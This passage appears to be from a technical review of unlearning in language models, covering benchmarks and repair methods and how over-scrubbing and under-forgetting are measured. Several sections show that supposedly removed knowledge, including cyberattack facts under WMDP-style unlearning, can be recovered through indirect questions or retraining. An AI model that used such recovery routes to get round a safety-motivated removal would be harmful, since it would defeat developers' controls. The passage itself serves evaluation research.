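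The method repeatedly asks the model to write Python code and list the packages it needs. A program checks each package name against a copy of the Python registry and sorts the tokens of the reply into three groups. The method applies ordinary training to the tokens of existing names, which makes them more likely, and NPO to the tokens of invented names. It also applies ordinary training to all other tokens, to keep the rest of the model's behaviour steady. An early version left these other tokens out of training, and the model's coding ability deteriorated severely. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

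For example, a prompt about a web framework initially led the model to recommend two invented packages, "wsgi" and "asgi". During training, their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of two real packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose from almost zero to nearly one. The paper compared the full method with simpler ones on two DeepSeek coding models. The table gives the percentage of package names that were invented and the average score on four coding tests.

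| Method | 7B model: invented names | 7B model: coding | 16B model: invented names | 16B model: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent on invented names | 7.2 | 67.0 | 13.8 | 77.4 |
| Full method, real names only | 12.1 | 68.1 | 24.1 | 64.0 |
| Full method, invented names only | 12.4 | 68.7 | 7.1 | 62.0 |
| Full method | 2.6 | 68.6 | 6.1 | 73.2 |

The full method removed 88 percent of the invented names on the smaller model. The average coding score rose slightly, although the score on one of the four tests fell by about three points. On the larger model, the method removed 78 percent and lost about four points. Raising the probability of real names and lowering that of invented ones worked better together than either did alone. Even simple gradient ascent did well and barely harmed coding, probably because it penalised only the few false tokens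 rather than a whole text.

The researchers trained on 20 prompts, selected because they led to invented names, and tested on two rewordings of each. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks. The registry shows only that a package exists, so a model could score perfectly by recommending real packages that don't do the job. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the method would treat it as real and make the model recommend it more often.

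These limits matter for extending the method to people or history, where no registry lists every true statement. *LLM Ghostbusters* excludes open-ended factual claims for this reason. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieved documents in place of a registry. Its method marks words that the documents don't support and that the model gives low probability over repeated runs, traces them to a small set of internal units, and learns to turn those units down. But a statement can be true even if no retrieved document supports it, and the paper acknowledges that retrieval errors may call for correction instead of removal. Its tests on TOFU measure forgetting and general utility, so they don't show whether the model hallucinates less.

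### How unlearning can both cause and reduce hallucination

The results on famous people and on packages are compatible because the two kinds of training suppress and reward different answers. When a developer suppresses a true answer, such as *Carrie* as the title of King's first novel, its probability has to go to a false answer, a refusal or nonsense, and counterfactual tuning rewards one of the false answers. When the developer suppresses an invented package name, a correct name may still be available, and the full method in *LLM Ghostbusters* rewards it.

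The harm to unrelated subjects seems to depend more on what the training rewards than on suppression itself. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, gradient ascent and NPO suppressed true answers but reduced the non-hallucination rate on unrelated queries by only 0.02 to 0.05. The largest falls followed methods that rewarded false statements. In the package experiment, the suppressed answers were false. On the larger model, suppressing invented names alone removed about three quarters of them, while rewarding real names alone removed only about an eighth. Rewarding real names still helped to protect other abilities, since the larger model's coding score fell by about 15 points without that reward and by about four with it.

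Ye and colleagues measured hallucination outside the subject of the unlearning, while the package study measured it inside. The package study's coding scores show that the training left programming ability mostly intact, but they don't measure whether the model invents birthplaces or book titles.

*LLM Ghostbusters* measured how far the training had shifted the smaller model's predictions on different kinds of request. The shift was 1.42 for questions about packages and only 0.08 for code, which the paper presents as evidence of a precise edit. But it was 0.99 for ordinary instructions, about 70 percent of the shift on packages, which is some reason to check whether hallucination changed there too. The measure doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones, so the model may have become more truthful on ordinary instructions, less truthful or merely different in style.

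## How a model can lose too much and still keep the target

An unlearning update can damage unrelated knowledge and still leave the target in the model, because it can affect the wrong prompts. It may suppress the target only in questions worded like those in the forget set, so that the model still gives the fact when the question is reworded, and also damage answers to unrelated questions that share the original wording. For a single method, though, over-scrubbing is roughly the result of too much training and under-forgetting the result of too little. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), Peleg, Singh and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for several methods, and the models forgot more of the target and kept less of everything else.

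### Two models with the same average

Suppose two developers each try to remove Marta Oduya's street address from the same model. They test both resulting models on 200 questions that the original model answered correctly, 20 about Oduya and the Halden Quartet and 180 about other subjects. They also ask where Oduya lives, and then who lives at her address.

| | Oduya and the quartet | Other subjects | Retain average | Where does Oduya live? | Who lives at this address? |
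|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18 of 20 | 162 of 180 | 90% | No answer | No answer |
| Model B | 0 of 20 | 180 of 180 | 90% | No answer | Marta Oduya |

Model A has become slightly less accurate everywhere. Model B has lost every fact neighbouring the target but still links Oduya to her address. Both models score the same on the retain average and the direct question, so their retain costs are also equal. The average hides Model B's loss because the neighbouring facts make up only a tenth of the questions.

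### Working a fact out from the facts around it

A model can also keep enough related knowledge for someone to deduce a fact that it no longer states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), Wei, Niu and colleagues give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. It still knows that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. They tested this with 200 facts for each of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The facts came from YAGO3-10, a database built from Wikipedia and other sources, and each model was confident of its 200 before unlearning. The test has three steps:

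1. A program follows chains of up to three facts from the target's subject towards its object. It asks the unlearned model about each fact, with Yes, No and Unknown as the possible answers.
2. It keeps the facts for which the model chooses Yes with enough confidence. The limit is an entropy of 1 bit, the value when a model splits its probability evenly between two answers.
3. A second language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads only the facts that the program kept and rates from 0 to 5 how surely the target follows from them.

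The effectiveness score is the average of

(rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before.

A fall from 5 to 1 gives a score of 0.8, and a negative score means the target has become easier to infer. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated a direct score, giving o4-mini only the target fact and the model's confidence in it. o4-mini's ratings of 50 targets correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

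Their locality score measures the damage as the share of 2,000 nearby facts for which the model gives the same answer as before. The table shows the results of fine-tuning the whole network on targets written as Yes/No/Unknown questions. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained facts. SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher, moving predictions away from the teacher's on the target and keeping them close elsewhere.

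| Method | Llama: direct | Llama: linked facts | Llama: locality | Qwen: direct | Qwen: linked facts | Qwen: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.796 | 0.622 | 0.262 | 0.890 | 0.816 | 0.733 |
| Random labels | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.992 | 0.051 | −0.012 | 0.882 |
| NPO | 0.232 | 0.102 | 0.957 | 0.794 | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.584 |
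| SCRUB | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |

SCRUB removed too much knowledge from Llama and still left part of the target. The direct score suggests almost complete forgetting, but about a third of the original support for inferring the target remained. The model also changed its answer on more than 85 percent of the nearby facts. Neither failure was visible in general benchmarks. The model's MMLU score rose from 0.633 to 0.638 after unlearning, and its score on a set of reasoning tasks also rose slightly.

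The low locality may partly reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. A model that picked one of the three answers at random would agree with its earlier answers about a third of the time, so a locality of 0.145 suggests that the model switched its answers systematically. The training had penalised "Yes" on every target, and Wei and colleagues suggest that this format causes abrupt changes in behaviour. If the model had just become less likely to say "Yes", the program would also have found fewer supporting facts, and 0.658 would overstate the forgetting. Training on plain sentences avoided most of the damage to Llama, but no method trained this way had a direct score above 0.211.

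One of their examples shows both errors on a small scale. Unlearning made a model uncertain that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, raising the entropy of its answer from 0.252 to 1.127. The model still retained two related facts, that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. These facts suggest the target without proving it, and o4-mini inferred it from them. Unlearning was not meant to remove either fact, but it weakened both, raising their entropies from 0.134 to 0.512 and from 0.110 to 0.441, though not enough to prevent the inference.

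Wei and colleagues argue that successful unlearning must also disrupt the supporting facts. Under a narrow request, that would be over-scrubbing, since who owns a building and who designed it are separate facts. Their locality score doesn't measure this loss because it excludes the supporting facts. NPO with LoRA looked like the best compromise on Llama, with a direct score of 0.690, a linked-fact score of 0.585 and a locality score of 0.936, but the model had kept only 6 percent of the original supporting facts. The same settings had almost no effect on Qwen.

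A retrained reference model might also infer the target from other texts, so whether such an inference counts as under-forgetting depends on the request. It does if it lets a stranger deduce someone's home address, but probably not if the developer only had to remove the influence of certain documents.

### One trigger, two errors

Peleg and colleagues built a test set, SUITE, to detect both errors around the same facts. It covers the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, with 25 facts to forget on each. For the shuttle disaster, the questions include these:

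| Kind of question | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How long after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Under-forgetting |
| Reversed | Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Under-forgetting |
| Indirect | How far into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | Under-forgetting |
| Same entity | When did the shuttle Challenger first fly? | Over-scrubbing |
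| Same form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres? | Over-scrubbing |
| Same word | How deep is the Challenger Deep? | Over-scrubbing |

Each forget question has 15 versions, which makes 45 wordings per fact. The model counts as still knowing a fact if its answer to any of them reveals it. The retain set also has general questions and sixteen tiers of topics increasingly distant from the target, from the shuttle itself to other accidents and space missions.

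Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in the style of an older benchmark, with direct questions as the forget set and related topics as the retain set. The table shows the percentage of target facts the model still revealed and the percentage of retained questions it answered correctly. JensUn trains the model towards a fixed refusal on the forget set and towards its original predictions on the retain set.

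| Method | Target: direct | Target: direct or indirect | Target: any wording | Same entity | Same form | Same word | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 | 36 | 70 | 86 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 42 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 96 | 16 | 26 | 58 | 85 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 64 | 88 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 34 | 56 | 84 |

The model produced by RMU, a method that disturbs a model's internal activity on the forget set, resembles Model B. Its average score over all the retained questions fell only from 51.1 to 46.9, and its general knowledge score fell by two points, but it failed every question about the shuttle that the original model had answered correctly. It appeared to have forgotten almost everything about the disaster when asked only direct questions, but indirect questions recovered most of it.

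A model can lose too much and still keep the target if unlearning is triggered by a name. Peleg and colleagues found that RMU disrupted the model's output whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, but not when it appeared in lower case. A direct question about the disaster contains the name and triggers the disruption, but so does a question about the shuttle's first flight, which should have been unaffected. An indirect question about the disaster leaves the name out and avoids it. When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L, while the RMU model repeated the word "Answer".

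The figures for "any wording" may overstate what a model still knows. The answer to every reversed question is the topic itself, so a model that guesses "Challenger" whenever someone describes a shuttle disaster could appear to know all 25 facts. Peleg and colleagues had no retrained reference model to measure how often such a guess would succeed. The indirect questions are better evidence because each has its own answer. The same-entity scores move in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 questions per topic, so RMU's fall from 44 to 0 probably means it lost 11 answers. But same-entity scores fell by at least 28 points under every method tested.

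They then repeated the training with SUITE's own training questions, which include reversed questions and retained examples that share the target's entity, form or vocabulary. For gradient difference, the share of target facts revealed by at least one wording fell from 16 to 4 percent, and the retain average rose from 23.8 to 45.2. Both errors shrank, so reducing one does not always increase the other. For NPO, the share revealed fell from 96 to 12 percent, but the retain average stayed at about 40. RMU still revealed all the target facts.

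Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, trains the model to give a natural refusal even after it has begun the true answer. After they removed all four topics in turn, the Llama model revealed 3 percent of the target facts. Its same-entity score fell from 44 to 38.7, the smallest loss of the five methods compared. On a second model, Ministral-3-3B, the same-entity score fell from 38.7 to 29.3, so the facts nearest the targets were still the hardest to protect.

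### Questions that mix the two sets

Standard tests can miss these failures because they use separate questions for the knowledge to be forgotten and the knowledge to be kept. A method can score well by sorting prompts into these two groups, without removing any specific knowledge. In *Position* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues argue that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 percent used a test of this kind, and almost half used one of the same five benchmarks.

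One test joined two TOFU questions into a single prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should keep. The retrained reference model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to spot forget questions and then corrupts them, left the whole prompt unchanged and answered both correctly. Both methods had done well on single questions, but on the paired prompt the refusal-trained model over-scrubbed and ECO under-forgot. Gradient ascent's performance changed less when questions were paired, but its answers about retained authors were already worse on single questions.

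A second experiment used WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Thaker and colleagues took the harmless MMLU questions that serve as its retain set and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the unlearning texts. The original model generally did slightly better with this change, but after RMU, the model's accuracy dropped by 28 percent, to nearly the level of guessing.

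They also wrote a filter that blocks any TOFU question or answer containing a forgotten author's full name. It scored at least 99.7 percent on the forget set and 100 percent on the retain set without changing the model's weights. It missed one question-answer pair that gave only the author's last name, so a filter like this fails whenever neither the question nor the answer contains the full name.

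In a follow-up, the same group found that only some unlearning methods have this weakness to keywords. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark with mixed questions for four existing test sets. When they inserted terms from the unlearning texts as wrong options, RMU's accuracy fell from 61 to 50 percent, but the accuracy of gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB hardly changed.

Mixed questions are also hard for a model that has unlearned nothing, so much of the apparent collapse on the WMDP version of this test comes from the form of the prompt. Hu and colleagues used word overlap to measure how much of the original model's answer to a retained question survived. After gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.234 when the question stood alone and 0.056 when it followed a forget question. They gave no figure for the original model on mixed prompts, but *RA²* (2026), which reproduces their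 scores, puts it at only 0.238. Gradient ascent therefore kept about 24 percent of the original model's score on mixed prompts, almost exactly what it kept on single questions. NPO shows no extra loss on mixed prompts either, but gradient difference does, keeping 33 percent on single questions and 9 percent on mixed ones.

Among the benchmark builders, Dorna and colleagues, who include TOFU's lead author, come closest to replying to this criticism. They accept that evaluation is unreliable and propose to test the measures themselves. They check whether a measure distinguishes trained models from untrained ones, and whether its result holds after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, and after further training on the forget set. Word overlap scored 0.93 out of 1 for robustness to quantization, but only 0.48 for robustness to further training. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning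 via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the comparison to 20 measures. Both projects rank measures by how well they detect the target knowledge, so neither shows which measure best detects the loss of neighbouring knowledge.

Later studies support the claim that standard tests overstate forgetting. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts, reports that models could do well on standard tests of forgetting while the facts stayed recoverable. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic researchers found that 14 of 23 unlearned models still gave correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones on most questions they could once answer.

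### Which measure catches which symptom

No single score measures all the damage, and several common scores improve when the model gets worse. The table lists each symptom with a measure that can detect it and one that can miss it.

| Symptom | Measure that can detect it | Measure that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The target survives in another form | Reversed and indirect questions, and questions about linked facts | Direct questions |
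| Entity erasure | Questions about neighbouring facts, scored by their distance from the target | The average over a broad retain set |
| Loss of unrelated facts | An open-ended quiz on other subjects | A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU |
| Hallucination | Separate counts of correct answers, false answers and refusals | A hallucination rate that refusals or gibberish can improve |
| Fact–fiction confusion | Fixed questions about who or what is real and who created it, graded for truth | A count of traces of the target |
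| Over-refusal | Refusals on retained questions, alone and paired with forget questions | Retained questions asked only alone |
| Damage to sentence handling | Same-form questions, minimal pairs, and questions with the answer in the prompt | Average perplexity |
| Gibberish | Fluency ratings, separately for the target and for ordinary prompts | Accuracy on the forget set |
| Forgetting the target too much | Comparison with a retrained reference | Any score that keeps improving as accuracy falls to zero |

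Gibberish can be confined to questions about the target. After unlearning the four topics in SUITE, the gradient-difference model gave gibberish replies to 84 percent of forget questions, compared with 25 percent for NPO and none for JensUn++. All three models scored within a point of the original on MMLU.

The original model should answer every question in the same form, including the mixed ones, so that evaluators don't blame unlearning for difficulties the model already had. Token contributions can then help explain why a particular answer changed. Developers should also keep some question formats out of the method's development, as Thaker and colleagues recommend. They found that ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college" in the headings of the harmless questions. Without the headings, it classified only 37 percent of the questions correctly.

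Thaker and colleagues also suggest focusing on fine-tuned facts, because retraining a reference model is practical for these. For facts from the main training, a developer has to judge from the wording of the request how much of the model's change was intended.

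## Tests of methods meant to keep forgetting narrow

Any unlearning method does less damage when stopped earlier, so a repair works only if it reduces damage while the model still loses at least as much of the target as it did without the repair. The most informative experiments add one component to a method and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers have tested components that change the retained data, the strength and direction of each update, the tokens that training suppresses, and the model itself.

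### Training more on the target's neighbours

Damage concentrates near the forget set, as Dolgova and Stich predict for simple models, but most methods draw their retained examples at random. Xu, Qu and colleagues draw the nearest ones more often. Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling has three steps:

1. The original model processes every retained example once, and a program measures how far its internal representation lies from the forget set.
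2. The program ranks the examples from nearest to farthest.
3. The m nearest examples get a sampling weight of 1 + β(1 − rank/m), where β is a positive constant. All others get a weight of 1.

With m = 200 and β = 2, the nearest example has a weight of almost 3, the 100th a weight of 2, and every example from the 200th onwards a weight of 1. The program ranks the examples only once, because the distances changed by 1.1 percent on average during training.

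The sampling is part of a larger reinforcement learning method called KARU. The model writes answers about the target, and training penalises the tokens that carry the fact and rewards refusals. Another term spreads out the model's probabilities at those tokens. Xu, Qu and colleagues tested the method on famous people from the RWKU benchmark with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They added the sampling last, under two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer.

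| Version | Target, all prompts | Target, adversarial prompts | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO, random sampling | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO, neighbourhood sampling | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, random sampling | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, neighbourhood sampling | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Neighbourhood sampling recovered about a quarter of the lost neighbour score, and the average target score barely changed. But the model revealed more of the target in response to adversarial prompts, which are designed to trick it into giving the facts. Part of the gain repaired damage that KARU itself had caused. Under GRPO, the neighbour score was 70.4 before the researchers added the term that spreads out probabilities.

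For each point of target knowledge removed, the full KARU method loses 0.30 points of retained knowledge with GRPO and 0.37 with PPO, compared with 0.34 for NPO in the same experiment. KARU therefore does about as much damage per point removed as NPO, and its main advantage is that it removes more of the target.

Texts can be close in the model's representations because they share a subject or because they share wording. The sampling may therefore benefit from the same effect as the same-form questions that Chang and Lee used as protection.

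### Setting the strength for each example

EGUP, the method of Liu, Lou and colleagues, varies the strength of unlearning for each forget example. It represents a text by the average of its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model. It then compares each forget example with the average of the retained examples, and unlearns more strongly the less similar they are. The reasoning is that a retrained reference model would still predict a text well if it resembled the retained data, so unlearning should leave such a text mostly alone. The paper's abstract describes the opposite rule, but its algorithm and detailed explanation use this one.

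The method also needs a signal for when to stop forgetting. GPT-4o is given a few answers from a model that never learned the facts, and it writes a similar stand-in answer to each forget question. For example, one invented author writes French literature. The model that never learned about him guessed alternate history, and GPT-4o's stand-in was science fiction. Training compares the model's prediction error on the true answer with its error on the stand-in. According to the paper's explanation, a penalty holds back the forgetting once the error on the true answer is the larger of the two. The published pseudocode applies the penalty in the opposite case, so how this part works is unclear from the paper alone.

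Liu, Lou and colleagues added EGUP to NPO with a retain term and made Llama-2-7B forget ten of TOFU's invented authors:

| Model | Forget quality | Word overlap, forgotten authors | Word overlap, retained authors | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without EGUP | 0.00008 | 0.456 | 0.568 | 0.591 |
| With EGUP | 0.965 | 0.302 | 0.793 | 0.620 |
| Retrained reference | 1 | 0.393 | 0.981 | 0.625 |

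EGUP closed more than half of the gap to the reference on the retained authors. On the forgotten authors, word overlap dropped from slightly above the reference to slightly below it. By that measure, the repaired model forgot too much about those authors, which is the error EGUP is meant to prevent.

In separate tests of EGUP's parts, the weighting by similarity improved forgetting but increased the error on retained data. The stand-in answers reduced that error, so they seem to provide the protection. EGUP also doesn't protect retained knowledge with every base method. On the news articles in MUSE, adding it to gradient difference lowered the score for retained knowledge from 22.4 to 0.

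### Projecting out the harmful direction

Zhou and colleagues remove the part of each update that, to a first approximation, raises the loss on retained texts. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, the forget gradient F is (3, 1) and a retained text has the gradient R = (2, 1). The program subtracts from F the part that points along R:

F − [(F · R)/(R · R)] R = (3, 1) − (7/5)(2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4).

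The dot product of the result with R is zero, so a small step no longer changes the loss on the retained text. But the dot product with F has fallen from 10 before the projection to 0.2, so a step of the same size now achieves only 2 percent as much forgetting of the target.

The projection can also shift harm to a text whose gradient it leaves out. The original update had no effect on a text with the gradient (1, −3). The projected update has a dot product of 1.4 with that gradient, so the loss on this text rises. With billions of weights, there are many more directions in which an update can avoid the retained gradients. But Zhou and colleagues compute those gradients from a small batch of retained texts, so the protection depends on how well the batch represents everything else the model should keep.

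They tested the projection on TOFU by adding it to existing methods. One test used SimNPO to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct forget 20 authors. Before unlearning, extraction strength, which is higher when the model can more easily reconstruct an answer from a partial prompt, was 0.706 for the forgotten authors and 0.648 for the retained ones. SimNPO alone reduced it to 0.184 for the forgotten authors and 0.464 for the retained ones. With the projection, it fell to 0.110 and 0.535. The projection therefore increased forgetting and avoided almost 40 percent of the loss on retained authors. It added less than 3 percent to the running time.

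Other combinations did worse. When NPO removed ten authors from the 3B version of the model, the projection lowered extraction strength for the retained authors from 0.145 to 0.133 and model utility from 0.483 to 0.433. In another test, a weighted form of gradient ascent removed knowledge of cyberattacks from a 7B model. Without the projection, accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell to 25.5 percent, about the level of guessing. With it, the model scored 55.0 percent, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions was 38.2 percent instead of 24.6, so the projection protected the model largely by preventing the forgetting.

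### Removing what many facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, work with the two quantities that training multiplies to calculate how a layer's weights should change. These are the activations, which are the numbers that enter the layer, and the gradients that come back from its output. The activations are very similar for "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is". In a small Llama model, unlearning the answer "Paris" disrupted the answer "Madrid" 84 percent as strongly as "Paris" itself, as estimated from the similarity of their updates. The disruption was 37 and 19 percent for the fictional capitals Solitude and Edoras, and about 10 percent for the fact that salt contains sodium.

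Suppose the activations are (4, 1) for the France prompt and (4, 0) for the Spain prompt. An update built from the France activations affects each prompt in proportion to the dot product of that prompt's activations with (4, 1), which is 17 for France and 16 for Spain. If the program removes the shared 4 before building the update, the update uses (0, 1) instead. The dot products are then 1 and 0, so the update affects only the France prompt.

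CIR finds the shared directions in the forget set itself:

1. It stores the activations and returning gradients for all the forget texts.
2. It calculates their average and their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most.
3. It subtracts the average direction and a few dozen components from each activation and gradient.
4. It multiplies what remains to get the weight change, and recalculates the shared directions after each pass through the texts.

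The method assumes that directions common to many texts represent general language and knowledge. Sondej and Yang note that this assumption may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may also be common.

They also tested a more familiar form of localized editing, which blocks changes to some of the weights. They unlearned the fact about Paris and used the fact about Italy's capital to predict which weights to protect. When they protected individual weights, the disruption to the fact about Madrid was 33 percent as large as the intended effect on a rewording of the Paris fact, compared with only 5 percent when they protected whole rows and columns. So an edit confined to part of a network can still disrupt other facts if it selects the wrong units.

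Sondej and Yang compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about cyberattacks. The base method, Circuit Breakers, pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set away from its original state. Every run trained the same layers and stopped once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5 percent. The researchers then retrained the model on other facts about cyberattacks to see whether the forgotten ones returned. After retraining, the model answered 57.2 percent of the questions correctly if Circuit Breakers had been used alone and 43.7 percent if CIR had been added. A further change to the loss function lowered this to 37.4 percent.

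According to the abstract, the method reduces accuracy more than 30 times as much as the best competing method does. A ratio that large means the competing method barely reduced accuracy, so the percentages are more informative.

### Choosing the tokens and the teacher

In *OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads the forget set and lists the tokens to suppress, such as names and places. The method then sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero in the target model's predictions and trains the model to match the result. Two other terms in the training loss limit the damage. One trains the target model to copy the predictions of two teacher models, the first trained on texts similar to the forget set and the second on texts in other styles. The other keeps the target model's predictions on Wikipedia text close to those of the original model.

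The researchers tested these terms on Llama-2-7B-chat, with the Harry Potter novels as the forget set. The table shows percent accuracy on four-option and two-option questions about the series and on MMLU, along with GPT-4o's fluency rating. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the four-option questions and MMLU, and 50 percent on the two-option questions.

| Training | Potter, four options | Potter, two options | MMLU | Fluency |
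|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 62.1 | 46.4 | 4.02 |
| Suppression only | 25.7 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 1.00 |
| Suppression and Wikipedia | 24.7 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 4.09 |
| Suppression and teachers | 25.0 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 3.37 |
| All three | 25.8 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 4.11 |

Suppression alone destroyed the model. The teachers preserved more general knowledge than the Wikipedia term did, but less fluency. With both, the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score and still scored at chance on the Potter questions.

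That level may be too low, because a model retrained without the novels would still know something about them from other texts. The results on 20 TOFU authors are clearer, because they can be compared with a retrained model. OBLIVIATE matched the retrained model's utility almost exactly, but its perplexity on the forgotten texts was about 17 quadrillion, compared with 39 for the retrained model. By that comparison, OBLIVIATE forgot the target far too much, although the paper's tables mark higher perplexity as better. The paper also reports that the model sometimes gave gibberish or blank replies to highly sensitive prompts.

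### Separating subjects before unlearning

A developer could also make the model easier to unlearn from in the first place. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million weights. In every layer, they reserved a small group of weights for biology. The special training steps treated articles in three ways:

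- Biology articles changed only the reserved weights.
- A tenth of the other articles went through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that the model learned to work without them.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

These steps made up 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the six models' training, respectively. Using more of these steps made a model's representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects. The researchers then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model without using any information about the reserved weights. They compared the damage once each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

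Weighted gradient ascent and RMU raised the loss on retained subjects about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the ordinary one. RMU did very little damage even in the ordinary model, so its fourfold difference is between two small amounts. The third method trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. It did about 1.3 times as much damage in the ordinary model as in the separated ones, but the margins of error overlapped.

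Wybitul and colleagues also measured the loss on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and were absent from the unlearning data. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times less damage in the separated models. The third method showed the same ordering more weakly, and RMU showed no clear pattern.

Because the data and unlearning methods stayed the same, this is stronger evidence that overlap inside a model causes collateral damage than a correlation would be. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties too. Using this training as a repair also requires the developer to choose the subject to be unlearned before training begins. That might be possible for hazardous biology, but not when a person later asks for their address to be deleted.

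### Which kinds of damage the tests could detect

Most of these experiments report averages that combine several kinds of damage. For each experiment, the table lists the test that comes closest to measuring entity erasure and damage to sentence handling.

| Repair | Entity erasure | Sentence handling |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood sampling | Questions about facts linked to a real person | Variety of word sequences in ordinary replies |
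| EGUP | Questions about other invented authors | None |
| Gradient projection | Reconstruction of answers about other invented authors | None |
| CIR | None after unlearning | Average loss on Wikipedia text |
| OBLIVIATE | None for linked people or works | GPT-4o's fluency ratings |
| Separated training | Average loss on neighbouring subjects | The same average loss |

Only the test of neighbourhood sampling comes close to measuring whether a model that has been made to forget a real person still knows about that person's colleagues or works. In their main results, these studies neither count false answers on unrelated subjects nor test whether the model confuses real and fictional things. The methods may reduce both problems, but a better utility score doesn't show that they do. Ye and colleagues tested conflict-free substitute facts, which address false answers more directly, but they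 didn't count false answers on unrelated subjects either.

### Can a developer teach the lost knowledge again?

Eldan and Russinovich suggested in 2023 that a developer could fine-tune the model on any knowledge it lost unintentionally. This would solve the problem if it restored the neighbouring facts without restoring the target, but Sondej and Yang's experiments suggest that the target can return too.

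Sondej and Yang analysed 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining on other facts from the target's field. They split each run at the point where loss on retained text had risen by 0.1 percent. Retraining usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point, but not the forgetting that happened before it. They suggest that the later updates mostly damage general representations that the target shares with harmless facts, so retraining on the harmless facts repairs those representations and makes the target available again.

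Something similar can happen during unlearning. In one run with Circuit Breakers, the model lost knowledge about cyberattacks, and then training on retained text abruptly brought much of it back.

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, so it may differ for other models. They measured whether the target knowledge returned, but not whether retraining restored the particular neighbouring facts the model had lost. Some of the recovered accuracy may also come from better guessing. The correct answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the cyberattack questions that improved after retraining, compared with 14 percent of the rest.

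The choice of repair material could also matter, because Yoon and colleagues found that shared wording does more than shared topic to bring back forgotten content. The same-form questions that best protect a model during unlearning might therefore be the riskiest to use afterwards. A developer who retrains a damaged model should repeat the tests on both the target and its neighbours.

### Instructions and filters as a comparison

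Guardrails such as a prompt instruction or an output filter do not change the model's weights, so the model has no lost knowledge to relearn. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues proposed them in 2024 as a baseline for unlearning methods.

On RWKU, the instruction that Jin and colleagues tested left the model with a score of 12.8 on the target and 55.7 on neighbouring knowledge. KARU with GRPO, on the same base model, left scores of 22.6 and 71.1, so it suppressed less of the target knowledge but preserved more of the neighbouring knowledge. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments started from slightly different scores.

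Anyone with the weights can leave out the instruction, so guardrails are an option only for a company that runs the model itself and needs to suppress certain outputs.
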